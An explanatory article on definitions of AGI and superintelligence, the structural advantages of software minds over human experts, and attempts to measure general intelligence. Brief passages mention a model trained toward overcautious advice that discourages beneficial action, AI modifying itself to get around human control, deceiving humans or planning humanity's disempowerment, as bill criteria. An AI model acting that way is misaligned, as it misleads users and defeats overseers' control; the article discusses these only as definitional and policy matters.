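# Superintelligence: how it is defined, and the advantages AI systems could hold over human experts

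## What is superintelligence, and how does software differ from a human expert?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks, from proving theorems to running a company. Writers disagree about which people it must outperform. Some mean any single person, however gifted, while much stricter definitions require it to outperform large groups of experts working together.

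Discussions of superintelligence usually also cover the advantages software has over human experts. An AI system does not tire. Its owner can run it faster on better hardware and can copy it, and the copies can pool what they learn and exchange messages at machine speed. These advantages would matter even if AI systems never became more skilled than a good professional, though how much depends on how present systems work.

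### The parts of an AI system

Most of the leading AI systems of 2026 are large language models. A model is a trained AI system whose behaviour is determined by its weights, a very long list of stored numbers. Developers set the weights through training. They feed the model enormous amounts of text and other data, later give it tasks with scored answers, and adjust the weights little by little so that the outputs improve. Each use of the trained model takes far less calculation than training did and does not change the weights. The calculation involved in training or running a model is usually called compute.

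A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Its context is all the text and other input it can take into account at one time. Each running instance is a copy, and many copies can run from the same weights at once. When two people question the same model at the same moment, each uses a separate copy, and neither copy has access to the other's conversation. An agent is a model set up to pursue a task over many steps, with tools such as a browser or a code runner.

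Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a context of one million tokens, enough for several novels, and a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, both typical of a leading model of 2026. The cutoff exists because training ends before the model is put to use. Information about later events can reach the model only through its context, when a user pastes it in or an agent looks it up. A human expert keeps learning on the job, while a model's weights do not change in ordinary use.

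### From Good's machine to Bostrom's three forms

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out most of the argument in the early 1960s. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he expected intelligent machines to link up and act as one, giving them an advantage over human committees, which "have to communicate via the slow medium of speech". He guessed the date would be 1978.

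Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gives the definition that later writers quote: a machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that such a machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

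Good was partly answering B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but thought that anyone who could build one could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. Good gave no calculation for the doubling, and the main dispute is still whether human-level AI leads to something far beyond it at little extra cost. Good's engineering guesses have held up better than the predicted date. Good expected computers to have a pulse rate perhaps a million times faster than the brain's, but the brain does vastly more in parallel, so Good assumed an artificial neural network on massively parallel hardware. That is a fair description of a modern language model, although Good also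 proposed connecting the neurons with tiny radio transmitters.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours but faster, and "strong superhumanity" for a better kind of mind. He doubted that running a dog's mind at very high speed for a thousand years of dog time would produce any human insight. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and thought most speculation about it relied too much on the weak version.

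The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three forms of superintelligence, where Vinge had two. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, only much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's example of a simulated brain running at ten thousand times human speed, which would read a book in seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds anything that exists now. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* says that corporations come closer to this form than to the other two, though Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than present human groups. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at any speed, just as people can do things that other animals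 cannot.

The forms suit different work. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one. Bostrom also held that any of the three forms could eventually build the others, so all three could achieve the same things given enough time. That may be right, but it concerns what a superintelligence could eventually do and doesn't explain how a human-level system would become one.

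### Equal skill, unequal position

Much of the confusion about superintelligence comes from failing to distinguish greater skill from the other advantages an AI system can have over an equally skilled person. Suppose a company employs two engineers, one a person and the other an AI system, who do equally well on average when given the same exam or the same bug to fix. The company then wins a contract that needs two hundred such engineers by Monday. It cannot copy the person, so it would have to find 199 more people who are equally able, and each would need months to learn the company's systems. But it can rent more chips and start 199 more copies of the AI engineer. Every copy begins with what the original knew about the job, provided that this knowledge is in the weights or in notes the company can hand over.

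The AI engineer here has a structural advantage over an equally skilled person because it is software. An exam given to a single copy does not measure this advantage. Small structural advantages also add up. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, calculates that a mind 10% faster than an equally skilled rival gains more than an extra month every year.

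In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the essayist and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that even people who expect human-level AI soon mistakenly focus on how smart each model will be, when the advantages that matter have "nothing to do with raw IQ". A firm could run a million copies of its best AI engineers with their judgment and tacit knowledge intact. Because it would spread the cost of training over all the copies, it could afford to train them far more deeply than any person. Patel is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work, but the premise about copying is much safer, since any program can already be copied.

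Copying an AI system cannot supply a skill it lacks. Vinge made a similar point about speed when he doubted that running a dog's mind faster would produce human insight. If the AI engineer cannot design a safe bridge, two hundred copies of it cannot either, and every copy has the original's blind spots. The line between skill and structure is not always sharp, however. A system that can keep a whole codebase in view has a structural advantage in memory, and on many tasks this will make it look like the better engineer.

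### What the published lists have in common

Several authors have listed these advantages. Kaj Sotala's 2012 list has four categories. Hardware advantages are greater speed, more parallel processing and more memory. Self-improvement advantages include better algorithms, new specialised mental modules and a motivational system without boredom or fatigue. Co-operative advantages cover copying, shared goals, better communication and the transfer of skills. The fourth category, human handicaps, covers biases that a digital mind might lack.

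Bostrom lists ten advantages that AI systems could hold over humans, five in hardware and five in software. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints his list. The physicist Anthony Aguirre gives a shorter list of "structural advantages" in a footnote to Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*. Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) has the most recent list: input and output speed, internal processing speed, working memory and memorization, substrate independence, lossless replication, and high-bandwidth sharing of learning experiences.

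| Advantage | Sotala | Bostrom, in AI Impacts | Aguirre, in Keep the Future Human | Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not tire | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Runs faster | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Can be copied | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Pools what copies learn | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Communicates faster | yes | within one system | yes | yes |
| Copies share goals | yes | yes | no | no |
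| Can modify itself | yes | yes | yes | as a separate pathway |
| Larger memory | yes | yes | outside the footnote | yes |
| Moves between computers | hardware upgrades only | no | no | yes |
| Lacks some human biases | yes | no | no | no |

Speed, copying and pooled learning appear in every source. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, covers them in a few lines and adds never needing to sleep. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the writers have read one another's work. Sotala cites Bostrom's early papers, and Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind cite Bostrom's book. Still, Sotala and Bostrom were reasoning about hypothetical minds, many of them simulated human brains, while Genewein and colleagues could observe working language models and reached much the same core list.

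They also best explain why the items belong together. An AI system's code is a complete description of it, and people have that code. A digital computer can run, pause, speed up or slow down any code, and can copy a program along with its memory. Nearly everything else on the lists follows from these facts. Their selection rule explains the gap in the table for tirelessness. They wanted properties that grow with more compute, and a larger computer does not make a tireless system any more tireless.

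Genewein and colleagues also name disadvantages of software. The brain's analog computation could in principle use less energy than digital computation. They also report Neil Lawrence's argument that the narrow bandwidth of human speech and reading is partly an advantage, because it forces people to compress what they know into deep abstractions that a machine without this limit may never need to form. Training on human text gives models many of those abstractions, but the DeepMind team leaves open whether that is enough.

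According to Sotala, these advantages depend on two conditions. The first is sufficient hardware. Copying is of little use without enough computers to run the copies, and several of the other advantages grow with the hardware. The second is that minds must be easy to understand and modify. Better communication, skill transfer, shared goals, new modules and freedom from bias all depend on this to some degree, and they will be smaller if intelligence turns out to be a "swiss army knife" of special tricks with no compact theory behind it.

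Present-day models only partly meet the second condition, because they are easy to change but hard to understand. A developer can retrain a model, or part of one, in hours or days, but nobody can read through the weights and say what each does. Advantages that need only copying or retraining are therefore more attainable than Sotala might have feared, while those that require redesigning a mind from a blueprint are less so. In a commentary on Sotala's paper for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the philosopher John Danaher questioned whether digital minds would co-operate perfectly, since that depends on which algorithms they adopt, and self-interest might be useful to any clever machine. He found Sotala's list a reasonably strong case for decisive advantages over people, but a sketchier one for an intelligence explosion.

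### Larger memory

Human working memory holds four or five chunks of information at a time, according to the passage of Bostrom's book that AI Impacts reprints. Bostrom also cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about one billion bits in long-term memory, or about 125 megabytes.

A language model has rough counterparts to both. Its context serves as working memory and holds a million tokens in the Claude model above. Its weights serve as long-term memory. Patel observes that even a small model with seven billion weights contains more knowledge about both particle physics and leaking drains than any non-expert has. Stored at the common 16 bits per weight, that model takes up about 112 billion bits, roughly a hundred times the estimate for a person. The leading models are much larger.

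These ratios overstate the machine's advantage. Bostrom warned against comparing working memory directly with a computer's memory chips, and the same caution applies to tokens. A single chunk can hold a lot of information, as when a strong chess player takes in a familiar arrangement of pieces as one chunk. The long-term figures aren't comparable either, because the human figure estimates what a person has retained, while the machine figure measures the space available. Good recognized this problem in 1965. He estimated that a person cannot learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and a machine of that time could already store as many. The "near magic" of human memory is its ability to recall the right item unprompted. Models have become far better at this, but they may still fail to use a fact at the right moment when it is somewhere in a million tokens of context.

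The practical advantage is nonetheless large for work that involves a lot of text. A lawyer needs weeks to read a few thousand pages of case files and will have forgotten much of the early material by the end. A model can take in several books in seconds and quote any of them word for word. At Anthropic's prices for the same Claude model, reading a full context once costs $10, and re-reading it from temporary storage costs 25 cents. However, the lawyer comes away slightly better at the job, while the model loses its context when the task ends. Unless someone saves notes or trains the model on the experience, the next copy starts from the old weights.

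### Moving between computers

A model can run on any digital computer that is powerful enough, whereas a person's mind is tied to one brain. Researchers call this property of software substrate independence. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI system could move to a more powerful or more energy-efficient machine, perhaps even while running, and that parts of it could run on different kinds of hardware at once. It can also stop for any length of time and resume where it left off.

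AI software can run on different machines, and companies already make limited commercial use of this. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2 on its own platform and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2* page. If one machine fails, another with the same weights and the saved context can take over the work. A human expert cannot move into a faster brain, but existing models can benefit from a better chip once engineers adapt them to it.

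However, few computers are powerful enough to run a very large model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which is dozens of times the working memory of an ordinary laptop. It can move freely among data centres with the right chips, but hardly anywhere else. Transferring it over a connection of ten gigabits per second takes only about 13 minutes.

### Freedom from some human biases

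Sotala sorted human biases by their source. Some come from shortcuts that save mental effort. For example, people asked how much a company will grow over the next five years tend to answer an easier question, how fast it has grown so far, without noticing the switch. Others come from treating every mind as human. Others are social: people may have evolved to hold beliefs that win allies, whether or not they are true, and to reason backwards from a first emotional reaction. Sotala suggested that an artificial mind might never have these biases.

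That suggestion assumed a mind built from engineering principles. Language models learn from human writing, so they pick up human errors along with human knowledge. If most people who write about a growing company assume its past growth will continue, a model trained on their writing can learn the same shortcut. Greater ability may remove some of these errors. Sotala notes that people with higher general intelligence tend to show less overconfidence and hindsight bias, which suggests that the brain's limited computing power causes at least some of the flaws.

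Training could also add biases of its own, so a model isn't unbiased just because it is software. If the people who score a model's answers prefer cautious ones, the model may learn to advise against acting even when acting is the better choice, and every copy would then give the same slanted advice.

A more defensible version of Sotala's point is that bias is easier to detect in software than in people. Someone who has already answered a question cannot answer a reworded version as if they had never seen the first. With software, a developer can give each wording to a thousand new copies of a model, none of which has seen the other wording, count how often the answer changes, and retrain the model if it changes too much.

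## How are full AGI and superintelligence defined against human experts?

Definitions of superintelligence differ in which people the system is compared with, how many tasks count, and how far the system must outperform those people. A system can therefore meet one definition and fail another. For example, it can be better than a typical person at most office work but worse than an accountant at preparing accounts. Even a system that is better than every accountant may be unable to do in a year what a large accounting firm does.

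The same choices arise in defining artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper, describing systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" (quoted in *AGI*, a short guide by METR, an organisation that tests AI models). *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, coined the term again in 2001 for a book Ben Goertzel was editing. In that book, AGI meant systems that could solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones. This description included no human standard, so "general" referred only to breadth.

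Breadth and skill are separate. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". Few people now use the term so broadly. Musser finds that people have lately merged the idea of generality with that of superhuman intelligence, which is one reason two people can agree about what the models can do but disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

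### Individuals or everyone together

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This roughly specifies the tasks and the margin, but not which humans Bostrom meant. The signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), an open letter calling for a prohibition, object to AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Here too the comparison is unclear, because "all humans" could mean each person separately or everyone working together. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had at times talked about superintelligence in the second sense, as more intelligent than all humans put together.

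The two readings differ greatly. No single person could design a modern airliner, which takes thousands of engineers many years. A system slightly better than the best specialist in each branch of engineering would outperform every individual, but one copy might need decades to design the whole airliner.

In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), on their book's website, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares distinguish superhuman AI from artificial superintelligence (ASI). They call an AI superhuman if it is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals at solving problems and working out what is true, even if top humans still win at a few tasks. To be an ASI, it must leave both individuals and "real-world groups of humans" completely unable to compete with it in any practically important domain. This requires a very large margin, since a company that loses to a rival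 nine times out of ten is still competing. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly use the two terms interchangeably in the book, because they think a system could cause human extinction before it became an ASI.

### DeepMind's levels

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a graded scale that rates performance separately from generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the scale's lowest level, Emerging, as "equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human". A Competent system reaches the median of skilled adults, an Expert system the 90th percentile and a Virtuoso system the 99th. A Superhuman system outperforms all of them. METR notes that Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT at the Emerging level of AGI.

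Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected in 2025 that the scale treats generality as all or nothing. They proposed dividing generality into five levels as well, with the fourth requiring mastery of most human task domains and the fifth requiring mastery of all of them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that several levels make it harder to move the goalposts than a single yes-or-no threshold does, but that no fixed procedure governs how DeepMind may revise the levels or choose the tests.

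The scale also compares AI systems only with individuals. Its percentiles end at outperforming every skilled adult, so they don't measure whether a system would also outperform a research institute.

In a March 2026 follow-up, Burnell, Morris and other DeepMind researchers divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. For each faculty, they propose giving the same tasks to a system and a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, then calculating the percentage of adults the system beats. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used a similar standard, a well-educated adult, in a 2025 definition of AGI that *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) discusses.

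Such samples are suitable for comparing a system with ordinary people, but less suitable for comparing it with experts. Burnell and colleagues warn that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability. A thousand randomly chosen adults probably include no leading physicist, so a system could outperform all of them at reasoning and still be worse at physics than leading physicists.

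### Aguirre's full AGI

Anthony Aguirre's Keep the Future Human defines four grades of general-purpose AI, mainly by comparison with human experts. A human-competitive system performs tasks at an average human level. An expert-competitive system performs most tasks at the level of a human expert, but it has limited autonomy and occasionally makes stupid mistakes. "Full" AGI can perform essentially all human cognitive tasks "at or above top human expert level", without help or oversight, and can learn new skills and apply what it learns in new fields. Superintelligence is a system "far surpassing human capabilities across all domains, outperforming collective human expertise".

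Full AGI is a much higher standard than it may sound, because although some living person can do each task, no one can do all of them. A top heart surgeon, for example, is usually an ordinary programmer and knows little contract law. Aguirre therefore says that full AGI has the kind of intelligence that "large collections of top human experts would have if combined". He asks readers to imagine the ten most capable people they know of, including scientists, executives and writers, combined into one person who speaks 100 languages, never tires and works for less than the minimum wage.

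A full AGI has the range of skills of a group of experts, but one copy can't necessarily do as much work, because ten experts can work on ten problems at once and the copy has only its own time. It can, however, combine a surgeon's knowledge with a lawyer's directly, whereas the two experts would have to talk to each other.

Aguirre suggests picturing superintelligence as, at minimum, many AGIs, each much more capable than the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed with enormous memory and excellent coordination. The superiority could be in "generality, quality, speed, and/or other measures". The "and/or" suggests that a full AGI could become a superintelligence through greater speed alone, without any new kind of insight. Someone who doubts, as Vernor Vinge did, that speed can substitute for a better mind would reject that and would need a definition that specifies quality.

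### DeepMind's tens of thousands of experts

Genewein and colleagues set a much lower bar for AGI and define superintelligence much more exactly. They define AGI as a system about as intelligent as a single human, performing at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They equate this with the Competent level of the 2023 scale, although Morris and colleagues measured that level against skilled adults. The two medians can be very different for tasks such as interpreting an X-ray, which the median radiologist can do and the median person cannot.

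Under this definition, an ASI must exceed "large human-expert collectives" on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. This rules out systems such as AlphaGo, which plays Go better than anyone but does nothing else. The definition uses groups partly for convenience. A single ASI might consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and if the standard is high enough, nobody has to decide whether those copies count as one mind or many.

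They illustrate how high the bar is with an imaginary contest against tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many people as work in a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. The experts spend ten years on one problem, using the technology, textbooks and other cultural products available in 2010. An ASI must reliably outperform such groups in less time, "say by a factor of 10 or more", which means a year at most.

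The date keeps the standard fixed. People become more capable as their tools and education improve, so a system that outperforms today's experts might not outperform the better-equipped experts of 2040. If experts could use any future tools, superintelligence would be impossible by definition, because people could match any system by inventing their own ASI and giving it the problem. Genewein and colleagues judge that the experts in their comparison, who start from 2010, could not do this within ten years.

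Fixing the date works, though not perfectly. If the imaginary experts may invent tools along the way, they could end the contest with a useful language model, since real researchers went from 2010 technology to GPT-3 by 2020. The date also makes the bar easier to reach, because experts in 2010 didn't have the AI systems that help experts in 2026. An AI system could therefore count as an ASI under this definition even though a modern company of AI-assisted engineers could still compete with it.

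A standard can also change because people revise what they demand. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports a friend's remark that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, perhaps even superhuman. Fixing the technology at 2010 doesn't prevent this kind of change. A written definition helps more, as long as it stays the same.

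Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition that needs no date, called "human obsolescence". Under it, a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as with a large group of people. Top programs already seem close to this in chess, since a grandmaster who overrules one usually makes the move worse.

They set this definition aside for two reasons. First, it raises the bar, possibly by a lot. If people become far more capable by working with AI, they might still add something to a system that had long since overtaken any unaided group. Second, it could be misread as saying that people would be obsolete. Even if people could add no cognitive work, somebody would still have to use the ASI to produce things that people find worthwhile.

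The first reason is good if the aim is to mark the point at which AI overtakes human organisations. The second is mostly an argument against the name. Human obsolescence is also easier to test, an advantage that Genewein and colleagues do not mention. Researchers can give the same problems to a system alone and to the system with a team of experts, and compare the results. Testing a system against a human organisation would require assembling tens of thousands of experts and taking away everything invented since 2010, which nobody can do.

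### One system with two names

Aguirre would call a system full AGI if it matched top human experts at every cognitive task and could learn new ones, without being superhuman at any. Genewein and colleagues discuss nearly the same case, a system that performs at expert level but no higher across a broad set of tasks. They call it arguably "a form of artificial superintelligence" and place it between their AGI and their ASI. It is far above the median person but has not outperformed a whole research field.

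A forecast of "AGI by 2030" may therefore refer to either of two very different systems. Calling DeepMind's version "median-level AGI" and Aguirre's "full AGI" makes the distinction clearer. The step to superintelligence is larger from median-level AGI, which still has to surpass every individual expert and then large groups. Full AGI has already equalled or surpassed the individuals.

Real systems are unlikely to have such an even profile. Genewein and colleagues expect the first median-level AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models are already superhuman in many respects and are held back by their weaknesses in others. The label will often depend on how much weight people give to a system's weakest skills.

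### What AI companies mean

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition again does not specify which humans, but it covers a narrower range of tasks than the academic definitions. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that the phrase contains "a value judgement" about which work is economically valuable.

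Some business definitions don't compare AI with people. METR lists one based on $100 billion in profits and another based on world economic growth of 10%. Aguirre traces the first figure to OpenAI's contract with Microsoft but gives it as revenue, which would be much easier to reach. Either way, the figure measures sales as much as intelligence, because a company could earn that much from a narrow system that many people want, or fail to earn it from a highly capable one that costs too much to run.

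OpenAI has also described superintelligence in different ways. In 2024 the company had a five-level scale topped by "AI that can do the work of an organization", according to Fortune, which pointed out that neither AGI nor ASI appeared on it. The top level compares AI with a group of people without specifying the group's size, and a bakery is much easier to match than Boeing. In 2025 chief executive Sam Altman told Die Welt that AI would start to feel like superintelligence once it could make scientific discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own" (Fortune, 2025). A narrow system could arguably pass that test, since DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins, which biologists could not have worked out unaided. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman said that superintelligence would at some point be better at running a major company than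 "any executive, certainly me" (Angelo, 2026).

The company's most formal definition of superintelligence is in a policy paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). As quoted by The Decoder, it describes AI systems "capable of outperforming the smartest humans" even when those humans have AI to help them. This makes the standard a moving one, which Genewein and colleagues were trying to avoid. The definition also leaves open which AI the humans get, and the difficulty of meeting it depends on that. If they get an older model, the bar is moderate. If they get the same system, that system must do better alone than with a brilliant person's help, which is at least as demanding as human obsolescence.

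Anthropic uses another term, "powerful AI", which Lockwood, in notes on the subject, treats as equivalent to superintelligence.

These differences now affect public claims. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales replied in Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had "matched all human cognitive capabilities", and expected it to fail at trivial things that an eight-year-old can do. Both could be right, because the definition in OpenAI's charter covers only most economically valuable work, which seldom includes things an eight-year-old can do.

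### What lawmakers have written

Congress has passed a law that refers to AGI without defining it. Section 1535 of the defence act for 2026 orders the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), defines only "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem". Senator Mike Rounds's earlier bill for a similar committee, *Senate Bill 2604* (2025), did define AGI, as systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". Leaving the term undefined does little harm in a law that only sets up a committee to study the subject, but it would matter much more in a ban.

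The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to set up a federal testing programme, defines artificial superintelligence by three conditions. The AI must be able to work autonomously for long stretches in open-ended environments, must "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks", and must potentially be able to modify its own functions in ways that could plausibly get around human control. An AI that somebody could easily modify to meet all three conditions also counts.

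In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". This is a lower threshold than in news reports such as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), which described the banned systems as ones that exceed human cognitive ability. Under the summary's definition, a system only has to match human performance, and "a broad range" is a weaker requirement than "most". The definition doesn't require autonomy or self-modification. A system also qualifies, whatever its general ability, if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

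Taken literally, this would make median-level AGI a superintelligence, and a court might even find that it covers language models already on sale. That is a serious defect in a bill with prison terms of up to 20 years. One argument for a low bar is that a ban that applied only after a system had beaten tens of thousands of experts would probably come too late to enforce. The bill partly addresses this concern by also covering "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans or to help design biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Naming dangerous abilities seems a better way to act early than stretching the word "superintelligence" to cover systems that merely match people.

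President Donald Trump's use of the term sets no minimum level of ability. Roll Call reports that he plans to call AI in general "superintelligence" because the word artificial "makes it sound fake".

| Definition | People compared | Tasks | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, superintelligence | humans, unspecified | virtually all domains of interest | greatly exceeds |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | all humans | essentially all cognitive tasks | significantly outperforms |
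| Yudkowsky and Soares, ASI, in If Anyone Builds It | individuals and real-world groups | every practically important domain | people cannot compete |
| Aguirre, full AGI, in Keep the Future Human | top experts in each field | essentially all cognitive tasks | equals or exceeds |
| Aguirre, superintelligence | collective human expertise | all domains | far surpasses |
| Genewein and colleagues, AGI | the median person | most cognitive tasks | roughly equals |
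| Genewein and colleagues, ASI | tens of thousands of coordinated experts | virtually all tasks | better, in a tenth of the time or less |
| OpenAI, superintelligence, in The Decoder | the smartest humans, with AI help | not given | outperforms |
| Hawley and Blumenthal, ASI | humans, unspecified | most domains or tasks | equals or exceeds |
| Sanders and Casar, ASI | humans, unspecified | a broad range | equals or exceeds |

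### Is there a human level?

Aguirre begins his account by admitting that "there is no 'human level'", because people differ enormously in their ability to do any given kind of work. An AI may also be far above people in one ability and far below them in another. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects more formally that there is no agreed set of tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities into one score, and no fixed allowance of time and tools. It adds that people are not fully general either, since human skills fit a fairly narrow range of environments and cultures. The paper concludes that "human-level intelligence" is "a sociological comparison" and cannot serve as the basis for a theory.

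Aguirre accepts that the labels are crude but defends them as practical, because they mark points at which AI starts to affect society differently and people need words for those points. Percentiles remove some of the vagueness, provided researchers state which people and tasks they used. Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum with an underlying mathematical measure. They need only a clear gap between AGI and ASI, not an exact boundary for each.

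The objection is much stronger against median-level AGI than against superintelligence, because once a system beats the best people at something, it no longer matters how much the rest vary. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody can name the day computers began to play chess at a human level, but that day had passed by the time a program could easily beat the world champion.

The choice of tasks is harder to avoid, even when defining the highest levels of AI. Comforting a grieving friend takes thought and skill, but part of its value may come from a person doing it, so an AI system might never outperform people at it, however intelligent the system is. Definitions that use phrases such as "virtually all" or "essentially all" allow for such exceptions, but people can still disagree about how many there are.

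### How good is a group of experts?

Measuring an AI system against a group of experts is difficult because a group's ability depends on how it is organised. A hundred engineers with confused instructions may achieve less than ten who work well together, and on some problems a single gifted mathematician would do better than any committee. If the experts in the comparison are badly managed, an AI system could beat them without being especially intelligent.

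In a footnote, Genewein and colleagues define a collective's performance as the best that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from the whole human population could hypothetically achieve, either through its best individual or through a team of the optimal size. Under this definition, the group can never do worse than its best member, and an AI cannot outperform it merely because the humans were poorly managed.

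This makes the standard consistent but impossible to observe, since no group has ever been organised perfectly. Yudkowsky and Soares compare their ASI with real-world groups. Their standard is lower, but people could check it against actual companies and laboratories. The achievements of real research fields in the 2010s at least give a minimum for what the ideal experts could do. For example, several thousand physicists at CERN found the Higgs boson in 2012. An AI system that thought ten times faster would still have needed their particle accelerator and had to wait for the same collisions.

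## Can superintelligence be measured, and do the AI systems of 2026 reach it?

Determining whether an AI system meets one of these definitions requires measuring what it can do. The psychologist Edwin Boring conceded in 1923 that, as far as the new IQ tests were concerned, "intelligence is what the tests test". Brock (2026) quotes Boring in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* and argues that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in amounts.

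Researchers can begin comparing AI with people without that assumption. The number of bugs an engineer fixes in a day is a quantity, whatever intelligence may be, and so is the difference between two engineers' totals. Brock's objection matters once someone combines results from very different tasks into a single score, because they must then decide how much each task counts. The main proposals for measuring general intelligence weight tasks differently, so the same system can seem much more capable under one than under another.

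### The Legg-Hutter score

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked on DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI*, once collected 70-odd definitions of intelligence. In 2007 they condensed the common idea, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing actions, and Υ(π) is its intelligence. Each μ is an environment, which can be any program that takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards, such as noughts and crosses or a simulated stock market. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. Σ adds up the results over every possible environment, of which there are infinitely many.

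K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. These shrinking weights keep the infinite sum from exceeding 1. Any single complicated environment, such as running a hospital, counts for almost nothing, so complicated environments affect the score only because there are so many of them.

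Hutter had already described an imaginary agent, AIXI, that achieves the highest possible score. AIXI starts by treating every environment as possible, with a probability given by its weight in the formula. After each observation, it rules out environments that fit badly with what it has seen, or lowers their probability. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward across the remaining environments. The Legg-Hutter score is an agent's average reward in environments drawn at random with those same initial weights. AIXI always acts to maximise that average, so no agent can score higher. A chess program can beat AIXI at chess because the rules are built into the program, while AIXI has to learn them, but the program does much worse than AIXI in most other environments.

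No program can compute the score exactly, because none can compute K. Suppose one could. Someone could then write a short program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one that no program shorter than a million bits can produce. But that program is itself shorter than a million bits, so it can't produce that string, which is a contradiction. AIXI can't be built either, because it would have to weigh every possible environment program, including some that never finish running, and there is no general way to tell which ones those are.

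In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness approximated the universal intelligence measure by testing simple learning algorithms on randomly generated short programs, although success in such simple environments is weak evidence of ability in law or medicine. Results also depend on the programming language used to write the environments. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a deliberately unfavorable choice of language can make even AIXI behave very badly.

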